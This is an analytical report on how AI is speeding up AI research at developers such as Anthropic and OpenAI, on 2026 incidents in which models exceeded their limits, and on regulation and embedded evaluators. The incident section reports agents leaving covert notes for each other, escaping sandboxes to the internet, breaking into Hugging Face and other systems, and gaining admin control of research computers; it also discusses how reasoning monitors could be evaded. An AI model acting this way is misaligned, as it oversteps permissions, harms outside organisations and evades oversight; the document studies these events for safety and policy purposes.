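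A self-sustaining acceleration could also stop early. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminated all the computing power that process needs, training would become only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect such short-lived accelerations, especially in tasks where a computer can quickly check the result. They also think AI could become very good at improving algorithms without becoming much better at other economically valuable work. A developer could then make rapid progress on its own models while its customers noticed little.

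The feedback loop in this calculation runs entirely inside the developer. A slower loop runs through the economy, where better models bring in revenue that pays for more chips. A company that doesn't release its best model loses some of that revenue, though investors may make up the difference, and it still benefits from the faster loop.

### What the developers count

Anthropic argued in June 2026 that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring the speedup requires direct evidence from inside the companies. Anthropic and OpenAI both published such evidence in September.

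| Measure | What the developer counts | Result | How it can rise without faster progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic R&D Automation Index | Share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" | 26% in August 2026, under 1% in February | Claude may lead work that was not holding research up |
| OpenAI's agent-workdays | Hours that AI agents run, for each hour that people work | 3.1 in mid-August, below 1 before June | Agents may spend the hours on failed attempts |
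| Anthropic's merged code | Lines of code that each engineer adds per day | About 8 times the 2024 figure by the second quarter of 2026 | More code is not always better code |
| Staff surveys | How much more productive people say AI makes them | About 4 times at Anthropic, 1.4 to 2 times in METR's survey of technical workers | People may overestimate the help |

The Anthropic index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At AL5 it would find a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and introduce a solution without human involvement. Claude worked at AL3 or above in more than 90% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, Raj reported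 in *AI is now building AI*. It had not reached AL5 in any area Anthropic measured.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the index as a prototype that Anthropic built from Slack messages and other internal records. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The rise from under 1% to 26% is too large to be only a rating error, but a small change in how a model interprets "leads" could move the figure by several points. Supervising a task can also mean anything from checking every step to glancing at the result.

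OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as an AI that can do clearly specified research work under human direction, including work that would take a skilled researcher several days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

By mid-August the median member of OpenAI's research organization was using more than $600 of AI computing a day at customer prices, and the heaviest tenth of users each used more than $7,000. Agents were doing more of every kind of research work than in January, including running experiments and answering technical questions. Several teams that held office hours for technical problems saw attendance fall, and one ended its sessions to concentrate on other improvements. But planning what to study was still a minimal share of what agents wrote, and people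 still chose the research priorities.

Agents also still needed a lot of help. Between January and July, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours required at least one human intervention. An agent that needs a minute of help may still save a person several hours, but OpenAI doesn't report how long the interventions took, so outsiders can't work out how much time the agents saved.

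Faster research would interfere less with correcting mistakes in time if safety work sped up too. In a sample week in July, Anthropic devoted about 6% of its research computing power to safety, but for research that AI carried out, the share was about 12%. Anthropic cautions that computing power is an imperfect measure because some safety research takes many hours of human work and little computing power.

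### Why more activity is not faster progress

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, explains much of the difference between these figures and actual progress. Speeding up one part of a process leaves the rest as slow as before. If writing code takes 40% of a research project and AI makes it eight times as fast, the whole project goes about 1.5 times as fast. Even if the code appeared instantly, the project would go only about 1.7 times as fast.

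As Claude wrote more of Anthropic's code, human review became the step that held everything up, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. A company could let AI review the code too, which would remove the delay but also one of the main human checks on what a model does, and with it a chance to catch mistakes.

OpenAI's count of agent-workdays illustrates how activity can grow much faster than progress. If an agent's workday were worth as much as a person's, which is a generous assumption, OpenAI's 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday would give it 4.1 times as much research labor as its people alone. With the same equal weights as in the table of substitution, that would multiply research effort by 1.6 if labor substitutes poorly for computing power, by 2 if it substitutes partly, and by 2.3 if it substitutes easily. If software accounts for half of all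 progress, overall progress would then go about 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast. Some agents also need help or repeat each other's work, which would lower these estimates.

In its report, OpenAI also expects overall progress to lag behind its measures because research has many potential bottlenecks. Its researchers ran more experiments per person in August than in any other month since it began counting in January 2025. But its computing power also grew considerably in that time, so they would probably have run more experiments even without better agents.

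Activity is also a poor measure of the quality of the results, and the evidence on quality is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues report that in recent system cards, models generally beat people at optimization problems, even when the people have 8 to 40 hours, but seldom solve complex debugging problems. They also cite Trehan and Chopra (2026), who found that AI was weak both in research taste (judging which ideas are worth pursuing) and in carrying out the ideas.

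Some evidence suggests that AI's judgment is improving. Anthropic compared Claude's research decisions with those of its human researchers, and Cunningham and colleagues cite the results. Mythos Preview made the better decision 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models from 2025. Making a single decision well is easier than choosing a research question worth months of work.

Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), judged that performance on OpenAI's real research tasks had stayed flat. But OpenAI found that agents' success rate on the tasks its researchers gave them rose from January to July, at several levels of difficulty. An AI model judged which sessions succeeded, and researchers may have learned to hand over tasks that agents do well. Either the two accounts cover different tasks or one of them is wrong, and OpenAI has not published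 enough to tell which.

### How large the speed-up is

Anthropic estimated in its August 2026 Risk Report that AI had made its research significantly faster overall, though not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). That month, Claude was leading 26% of the company's research work, and surveyed staff had already reported a fourfold gain. Anthropic had commercial reasons to describe its tools as powerful, which makes the low estimate more credible. But it also had a reason to stay below a doubling, since a higher figure would have supported calls for stricter rules.

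METR has been skeptical of Anthropic's earlier evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, notes that people struggle to report accurately in surveys how much AI helps them. A 2025 trial by METR's Joel Becker and colleagues had found that AI made experienced open-source developers less productive. METR also argued that Anthropic had overlooked a further source of danger, the possibility that research could speed up substantially long before AI automated all of it.

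METR's later estimate for Anthropic, a doubling with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, describes how fast the models improved, while Anthropic's August estimate describes how fast its researchers worked. The two figures don't contradict each other, because some of the improvement METR found could come from extra computing power rather than AI's help. They also don't show that research doubled in speed between August and November.

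The evidence is consistent with a speed-up between about 1.3 and 3, most likely below 2 in the summer of 2026. Estimates above 3 are based on staff surveys or counts of code, and nobody has good evidence that there is no speed-up. In the earlier spare-time example, outsiders ran out of time at a speed-up of about 1.7, which is within this range. Small differences in the estimate therefore matter, and a regulator can't tell from these figures whether outsiders still have time to correct mistakes.

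It is clearer that the speedup from internal models is growing than how large it is. Agents at OpenAI went from working fewer hours than people to working three times as many in about three months. Forecasts of where this leads differ. In August 2025 METR asked experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, how likely it was that growth in effective computing power, which combines chips and software, would triple in speed by 2029. The median answer was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. These are different questions, since a system could be able to build its successor without tripling the pace of growth.

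Developers could narrow the range by publishing a few more numbers. Cunningham and colleagues ask for the growth of software efficiency inside each company, the share of technical advances that AI produced, and the division of research spending among people, data, experiments and AI agents. They found no public data on how much is spent running AI agents for research. They also suggest an inexpensive survey to test whether computing power is a bottleneck. A company would ask its research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If managers said that twice the researchers would hardly help, a large increase in AI agents would probably not speed up research much either.

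## Who noticed the incidents of 2026, and how long it took

Outsiders can only estimate how fast research moves inside developers, but several incidents in 2026 left dated records of how long people took to notice a mistake. In each, a model exceeded its permitted limits during internal use, training or testing. Times in the table start from the incident itself, and "unknown" means none of the accounts discussed below gives the figure.

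| Incident | Who noticed | Time to discovery | Time to disclosure | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-horizon model posts a result publicly, by about May 11 | OpenAI | Unknown, but probably short | At least 10 weeks | OpenAI paused access, added tests and a monitor, and restored access |
| Anthropic's models enter three organizations' systems during tests, from April | Anthropic, in a later review | 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest | 13 to 17 weeks for the earliest | Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests and tightened controls |
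| Google's incident, May | Unknown | Unknown | About four months, after press reports | Unknown |
| An OpenAI agent enters an Australian Medicare portal, June 18 | OpenAI, in a later review | 54 days | 84 days, to the Australian government | OpenAI began a review of past activity that will take months |
| OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face, July 11–13 | Hugging Face | Days for Hugging Face, nine days for OpenAI | Five days by Hugging Face, ten by OpenAI | OpenAI withdrew the model, extended monitoring and paused some training |
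| An agent in an OpenAI training run reaches a public chatbot, September 20 | OpenAI's monitor | About 15 minutes | Six days at most | OpenAI retired the model and paused most work with its strongest models |

### Warnings that OpenAI missed

The Hugging Face breach is the most fully documented incident, described in a technical report OpenAI released in August. In May the company was training experimental models, mostly in environments where agents had no internet access and no approved way to contact each other. Some agents were given tasks they could not complete and began leaving notes for one another in a shared software store. By May 26 some had reached the internet. Around that time an internal team noticed both an agent using the notes and forbidden internet access.

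That was 46 days before the breach, but the leaders who handled the security response in July did not know about the notes or understand what they meant, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

OpenAI began training a new, "highly persistent" experimental model on June 11, 16 days after the first internet access, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk by OpenAI. This model could read the notes that earlier agents had left. OpenAI confirms that the agents behind the breach had trained while the notes and the unintended internet access were available. It later reviewed the records and found that probing of forbidden systems and unauthorized communication had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model. Training had rewarded some of this behavior.

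Stix and colleagues had worried that a fault in one model could pass to the next. In this case the fault was in the training environment, and nobody has shown that any agent meant to influence a later model. But people inside the company had seen a warning sign, and a new model was still trained in that environment before anyone corrected the problem.

OpenAI had two more chances to act. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to a cybersecurity test whose agents were using the notes. The staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop. On July 5, after the agents' activity crashed the software store, OpenAI opened a security incident, took the store offline and rebuilt it. Tests resumed on July 7. OpenAI had fixed the weakness it found but had not changed the models' tendency to look for others, and by July 8 agents were back on the internet by a different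 route.

Hugging Face discovered the break-in through its own monitoring, which uses AI to sort real warnings from routine noise. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the attackers had reached some internal data and several credentials, but that the company had found no tampering with its public models and datasets. Hugging Face did not know who was responsible and reported the attack to law enforcement. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing The Wall Street Journal, says the company ended the attack two days after detecting it.

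Hugging Face also had trouble investigating. It first sent the attack records, more than 17,000 events, to leading commercial models, but their safeguards rejected the material because they could not distinguish investigators from attackers. Hugging Face then finished the work in hours with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, which it ran on its own computers. Releasing a model with strong safeguards may therefore help outside investigators less than the general argument for release suggests.

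OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17 (July 16 in Willison's timeline), but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On July 19 another alert led OpenAI to investigate its own test. Responders began stopping the test about five and a half hours after the alert, and in the meantime agents gained administrator control of a cluster of OpenAI's research computers. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled two after the attack. From this, the two companies realized they were probably investigating the same incident.

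OpenAI disclosed its role in the breach on July 21. Its first account described the attack but not the warning signs staff had seen in May, which the company acknowledged on August 26. Outsiders learned of the breach after five days, when Hugging Face announced it, and of OpenAI's role after ten. They learned of the first missed warning 92 days after it appeared.

OpenAI argues that better monitoring would have prevented much of this. It was already using monitors that read a model's written reasoning on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these tests. It says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI had improved the system by studying this incident, so the result is weaker evidence of how it would handle an unfamiliar one. Alerts also help only if someone acts on them, and no one acted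 on the alert of June 27.

### What companies found when they looked back

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company started reviewing 141,006 test runs on July 23, stopped all cybersecurity tests that day, and had found three break-ins by the next day. The earliest dated from April, so it had gone unnoticed for at least 12 weeks.

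The models were doing exercises that required them to break into fictional companies. Anthropic had told them they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner had left a connection open. In the most serious case, a model obtained several hundred rows of a real company's data. Neither of the two organizations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had noticed anything. In another case, a model published a harmful software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it. The registry's automatic security system removed the package after about an hour, long before anyone knew an AI model had made it.

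Claude Opus 4.7 carried on despite signs that its target was real. Mythos 5 correctly suspected that it was on the real internet, but then decided that it was not. The newest of the three, an internal research model, stopped once it realized that its target was real, although it had already broken in. Anthropic finds this somewhat encouraging but warns that three isolated cases are not a controlled comparison.

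One victim's disclosure led two developers to find faults in their own testing within eight days. Hugging Face published its account on July 16, OpenAI traced the attack on July 20, and Anthropic found its break-ins on July 24. If Hugging Face had not disclosed the attack, OpenAI would probably still have found the stolen credentials, but Anthropic might have waited much longer to look.

OpenAI found the Medicare case in the same way, by reviewing what its models had done. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, a Romanian report, says an agent looking for information on public spending on medicines got into the portal on June 18 and opened both public and private files. Australian authorities said it had not reached any individual's personal data. OpenAI identified the incident on August 11 and told the government on September 10, 30 days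 later. Anthropic took three days after identifying its break-ins to notify the organizations it could reach. A long investigation may explain some of the difference, but the government could not check its own systems while it waited.

The number of known cases grew as OpenAI kept looking. On July 28 OpenAI (2026) reported that its agents had used four accounts on other services during the Hugging Face attack, and a few more during other tests. By September 25 it had contacted dozens of organizations. Financial Express' *OpenAI pauses AI model training second time in 3 months* lists cases in which agents got past subscription barriers, used access keys that their owners had accidentally left public, or posted spam that website owners had to remove. In at least 53 cases, an agent had uploaded a ChatGPT user's image to an outside site. The users had agreed to let OpenAI train models on their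 data, but not to these uploads.

Some of the agents had visited US government websites. The Los Angeles Times article *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) reports that one agent reposted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere without being instructed to. Transluce, an independent AI evaluator, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack a Department of Education site. OpenAI has not confirmed this, and the department found no evidence of any effect on its website or databases.

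### Fifteen minutes to notice, two and a half hours to stop

Detection was much faster in September. On September 20 an agent in a training run was trying to identify a person from clues in a blog post. It was supposed to search only stored copies of web pages, but it reached a public chatbot on the live internet. OpenAI's monitor flagged this after about 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Mediafax. But the run continued for about two and a half hours. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) attributes part of the trouble to a failed kill switch.

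In August OpenAI had adopted a rule that responders must pause the activity behind any alert of the highest severity if they could not show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. If this alert had been rated that severe, they would have stopped the run more than an hour earlier. OpenAI later found other cases in which agents had reached outside services by the same route, and its monitoring had rated some of them as less serious than they were. When an agent didn't find what it wanted, reviewers had sometimes assumed that it had failed to get online.

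OpenAI had justified the run by assuming that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026) quotes the company's admission that the incident exposed a gap in its network controls. The training signal had correctly penalized the behavior, but too late to prevent the incident. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, points out that the incident happened despite the security upgrades OpenAI had made after July.

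### What the pauses did

OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with the model family behind the Hugging Face breach by July 23, but it then found another version running and shut that down on July 29. It also stopped training and using models derived from the one most responsible, and locked away the weights.

In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behavior, for its latest models intended for release. Its *Pacing our model development* describes the pause as a way to slow its most advanced training so that work on safeguards could catch up. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on August 26. OpenAI also began requiring reasoning monitors whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or tests.

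After the September incident, OpenAI paused all other training, testing and tool use involving its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and attacked its own system in further tests. It said it expected to have to pause again as AI develops.

Anthropic's response went beyond its cybersecurity tests to include organizational changes and a temporary halt in training, according to OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), a machine-written summary in a database of AI incidents.

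A pause on one model does not necessarily slow a company's research. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that when OpenAI restricted its Astra-class models in August, the computing power it gave them fell by about 59% the following week, while the amount going to its other models rose by about 17%, which made up for most of the fall. The restrictions still reduced the risk from Astra, but they gave people working on safety less extra time than the word "pause" implies.

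### Discovery against the pace of new models

OpenAI started training one experimental model on May 7 and another on June 11, 35 days later. By comparison, 55 days passed between the first internet access on May 26 and the link with Hugging Face on July 20, and the Medicare incident took 54 days to notice. At that pace, a developer can start training at least one new model before it understands what the previous one did. Anthropic's earliest break-in went unnoticed for more than 48 days, the time between its releases of Claude Opus 5.5 in September and Fable 5.2 in November.

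These delays matter more because research automation speeds up progress. If research is going 1.3 to 3 times as fast as it would without AI, a 55-day delay allows as much progress as about two to five months would without AI. The earlier example with the spare-time formula assumed that people recognize a warning sign on the day it appears. In these cases, recognizing the problem took most of the time, and the first technical response usually followed within hours or days.

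The incidents don't show how much time there is to correct mistakes, because none passed a point of no return. People corrected every fault they found, and the known harm was limited. OpenAI's detection time fell from weeks to minutes, which is the best evidence that internal correction can improve and supports the case for monitored internal use. Both companies published detailed accounts of their own failures. Altman said in late September that the Hugging Face breach was still the most severe event OpenAI had seen.

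OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble weeks before the breach but judged that a test could continue, and two of Anthropic's victims noticed nothing. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, wrote in Planned Obsolescence that it was a major warning shot and "might be the last one we get". The agents often wrote in plain words that they were going beyond their task, which made them easier to detect than future agents may be.

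On balance, developers corrected faults quickly once they understood them, but they were much less reliable at understanding them early. This conclusion rests on only a handful of incidents. The table also leaves out faults that nobody has noticed yet, so it probably understates the typical delay.

The tests also exaggerate how often models would behave this way in ordinary use. OpenAI and Anthropic had switched off some standard safeguards to measure what their models could do. OpenAI later found that the tendency to attack its infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when a model ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. Developers will still need to test models without those safeguards, so the risk remains during development.

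Most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. OpenAI commissioned METR and Redwood Research, a safety research organization, to investigate the Hugging Face attack, but asked them to examine only the events of July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Outsiders therefore have only OpenAI's account of how its staff handled the warnings of May and June and responded after July 19.

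Every incident in the table left traces outside the model's own work, such as unusual network traffic, a public post or a break-in at another company. A model that slightly altered the results of an experiment would leave no such trace, and the people most likely to notice would be the researchers relying on its work.

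## What regulators and outside evaluators can see before release

Governments learned of some of the 2026 incidents only when the company responsible told them, in one case 84 days after the event. There are a few ways to shorten this delay. Legislators can make developers report on the models they use internally, developers can disclose more than the law requires, and independent evaluators can work inside the companies. Employees can also speak out, as they did to Axios in November. Most of these arrangements help outsiders see a problem but give them no power to stop it.

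### What the laws require for internal use

Laws in California and New York address developers' internal use of AI. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares the two states' laws with the EU's AI Act and a bill in the US Congress, as all four stood in January 2026. The EU has added a Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show how they will comply with the Act.

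| Law | Whom it binds | From when | Duties for internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, with the fullest duties for those whose revenue exceeds $500 million a year | January 2026 | A published safety framework that covers internal use, a confidential risk summary every three months, and incident reports within 15 days |
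| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of the same size that develop, deploy or operate a model at least partly in New York | January 1, 2027 | Nearly the same, with incident reports within 72 hours and registration with the state |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most capable | August 2, 2025 | For models within the Act's scope, risk assessment throughout a model's life and reports of serious incidents |

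The starting date for New York's law comes from Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026). The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* lists Illinois' SB 315 with the two state laws among the transparency bills that Anthropic has backed.

In California and New York, "deploy" means giving a third party access to a model, so developers owe the public a transparency report only at release. Large developers have separate duties for internal use. They must explain how they assess catastrophic risk from their own use of a model, including the risk that it gets around human oversight, and they must review their assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company. Summaries of these assessments go to the state but not to the public.

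A three-month cycle is slow for this purpose, because if staff start using a model the day after the company files a summary, the state might not hear of it for three months. In the earlier spare-time example, a three-month lag uses up all of outsiders' spare time once research runs at twice its normal speed. Anthropic had no such deadline and told the public about Mythos Preview after 42 days.

The deadlines for incident reports are much shorter, and both states cut them to 24 hours when people are in imminent danger. But the time is counted from when the developer discovers the incident. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took 54 days to notice what its agent had done and another 30 to tell the Australian government. A 72-hour rule that covered such a case would have shortened only the second delay, to three days at most.

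Employees might notice problems sooner. SB 53 requires large developers to give some employees an anonymous way to report concerns and to update them monthly on the investigation. This protection covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who trains models may not qualify. The RAISE Act has no equivalent protection.

California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face breach one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A lawsuit can punish a company and deter others, but it comes after the incident.

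### Whether EU law covers an unreleased model

Lawyers can argue either way about whether the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models apply before release. The argument against is that Article 2 applies them to providers who place a model "on the market", and a company that keeps a model to itself has not obviously done that. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

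Kwon and Casper favor the argument that the Act covers internally used models because developers build them into systems. The Act treats an AI system as "put into service" even when the provider supplies it for its own use. Under Recital 97, in the Act's preamble, when a provider builds its own model into a system and puts that system into service, the model should count as placed on the market. Staff can rarely do much with a bare model, so they connect it to tools, code and company computers, which makes it part of a system. On this reading, the Act covers most models that developers have put to work internally.

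Kwon and Casper also think the Act's research exemptions are narrower than they look. One covers systems built and used solely for scientific research, such as models that safety researchers deliberately make misaligned for study. A company that uses a model to speed up its commercial development should not qualify.

However, the same recital exempts a provider's own model used for purely internal processes, as long as these are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. The question is then whether research automation is essential to a product. A model that writes the training code for next year's commercial model arguably is, but a company could reply that the product does not exist yet. Recitals guide the interpretation of EU law but are not themselves binding, so a court could give this one little weight. A regulator would also have to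 decide whether a model used only by staff in California is in service in the EU.

Developers who sign the Code must assess risks throughout a model's life, but they must submit a detailed report, with test results, only when they place the model on the market. For a model that stays internal, regulators mainly receive a high-level description of the company's safety procedures. The detailed report must describe how the developer has used the model to build, oversee and test other models. If the report is due only at release, regulators will read about these uses after they have happened.

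### Three gaps in the rules

Kwon and Casper found that all four sets of rules share three weaknesses, which they trace to laws designed for products that a company finishes, tests and then sells.

One problem is that the scope is uncertain, because neither California nor New York defines "extensively". A developer can decide for itself whether a hundred engineers using a model for a month counts as extensive use. The federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, has a larger gap. It would prohibit companies from deploying a model that does not comply, but it defines deployment as access outside the developer's custody, so a company could run a powerful research model internally for years without triggering the prohibition.

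*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large AI developers as companies, much as American law regulates banks and insurers, instead of regulating particular models or uses. A developer's duties would then not depend on whether it had deployed a given model.

Another weakness is that companies report at fixed times while internal models change continuously. Kwon and Casper imagine a model that a company assesses in January, then spends February training further on company data and connecting to new tools. By March the model can do much more, but the company has judged each change too small to report. The EU ties reassessment to changes in ability instead of dates, but the provider still judges whether a change is material. In 2026, OpenAI started training two experimental models 35 days apart. At that pace, a developer could start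 two or three training runs between quarterly summaries.

Regulators still lack information about unreleased models. Under the federal bill, the Department of Energy could demand a developer's code, training data and model weights, but it would first have to know which company to ask. An internal model does not attract the users, researchers and reporters who would alert officials to a released one. New York's register will show officials which companies to ask, but it will not list their models. The state summaries give them somewhat more information, but regulators receive no underlying test data and cannot independently check what a company writes.

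Regulators in other industries get information earlier. Inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission work at American nuclear plants and can read monitoring data as it arrives. Drug companies must submit their trial plans to the Food and Drug Administration before they test a drug on people.

### What developers could disclose

The laws do not specify what a useful report on internal models would contain. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* proposes questions in four categories.

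- Capabilities: how internal models score on a few tests of research and programming skill, how they relate to released models, and what share of the company's AI use runs on them.
- Usage: which tasks the models do, how long they work without human direction, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.
- Safety mitigations: how staff monitor the models, and whether anyone has tried to get a model to fool the monitors.
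- Governance: which uses the company forbids, who has access, and what staff plan to do if a model behaves badly.

Answers about capabilities would remove much of the guesswork about the capability gap. Answers about usage would show how many human checks remain in building the next model. Before July, a question about planned responses might have exposed a weakness at OpenAI, which was that on-call staff could let a test continue after an alert.

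The researchers acknowledge that each answer could harm the company. Details of computing power might reveal a new training run long before release, and news that a company was shifting resources to internal research might push its rivals to do the same. A full description of the safeguards could help attackers, or a misaligned model, evade them. They suggest giving the public general summaries and giving regulators and trusted evaluators full details, under confidentiality agreements where necessary. Companies could tell regulators first and publish after a short delay. The researchers also propose that companies report test scores at every major update or every 90 days, whichever comes first.

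Redaction would protect most trade secrets, but regulators or evaluators might still dislike what they read. The researchers concede that it cannot remove this risk to a company's reputation. The risk is also why disclosure might change companies' behavior.

### Evaluators inside the companies

An evaluator who works inside a developer does not have to wait for a report. On September 12, 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving embedded evaluators access close to an employee's, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

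Seventeen days later President Trump and six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The agreement is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company promises controls on its models, an internal team to check the controls, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them all. The controls apply during training as well as deployment, so the Accord covers models that nobody outside the company has used. But it does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, and the companies will work out standards among themselves.

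Anthropic announced its first arrangement on October 15. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and safety practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted content, according to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story published by NDTV. Earlier that week, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish.

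Anthropic is developing three levels of access for outside evaluators, and METR is at the highest. Evaluators at the lowest level investigate narrow questions and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, started at that level by reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four groups in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table compares access at the two companies.

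| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later its monitors | A narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against control, in training, tests and internal use | OpenAI can withhold information and selects the staff Apollo may question |
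| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar behavior | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI approves in advance |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported several of these limits and found that OpenAI could in many cases approve each member of an evaluation team. Mother Jones' parent organization is suing OpenAI, but the evaluators' own announcements also describe limited access. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced a team of six for four months under "scoped rules of access", and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* announced a six-week pilot.

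In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter Don't Worry About the Vase, welcomed the choice of evaluators but concluded that the terms do not meet Altman's pledge. He noted that OpenAI tied the pilots to the weaker promises in the Accord and did not mention the pledge. He still hopes the pilots will lead to fuller access.

The terms protect the evaluators in some ways. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. But Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm it. An evaluator could therefore learn of a problem in a conversation and be unable to describe it publicly.

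METR has also assessed models inside several developers in a single exercise, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. It plans to repeat the exercise periodically, whether or not the companies release anything.

### Amodei's proposals for a law

Evaluators now work at the invitation of the companies they examine. In a November essay, Amodei proposes making their presence compulsory, as one of five principles for federal legislation. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for the government to be able to block the deployment of dangerous models, and a framework published with it would have required a risk report at least every six months. The November principles cover internal use more extensively.

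Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), an article hostile to Anthropic, gives the fullest list of proposed rules. First, a developer would have to assess a new model's risks before training it or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents to the public. It could share the most sensitive material with regulators or evaluators only. Second, government agencies or licensed outside organizations would test models for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, and would try to break the security around the weights. If they found an unacceptable risk, the government could block the model's release or its internal training and use, through a defined administrative process. Third, every leading developer would have to accept embedded evaluators, either government staff or licensed private groups.

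The other two principles concern the pace of research and include a waiting period before a stronger model may help build its successors. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he does not want compliance to protect a careless company from lawsuits.

An assessment that reached a regulator before internal use began would eliminate the regulator's information lag. When regulators learn of a model months into its use, each week they spend deliberating shortens the correction window. If they can block internal use beforehand, deliberation delays the company instead, because the window does not open until use begins.

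### Four objections

Trade secrets are the hardest problem for evaluators. A person familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that information a company considers crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. Model architecture is an example. Many of the monitors that caught misbehavior in 2026 read a model's written reasoning, and a change in architecture could move more of that reasoning out of the text. Evaluators who cannot examine the architecture may not be able to tell how long these monitors will keep working. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic fears leaks because evaluators may also work for its competitors, but it says it will generally try to share architectural details when the risk justifies it.

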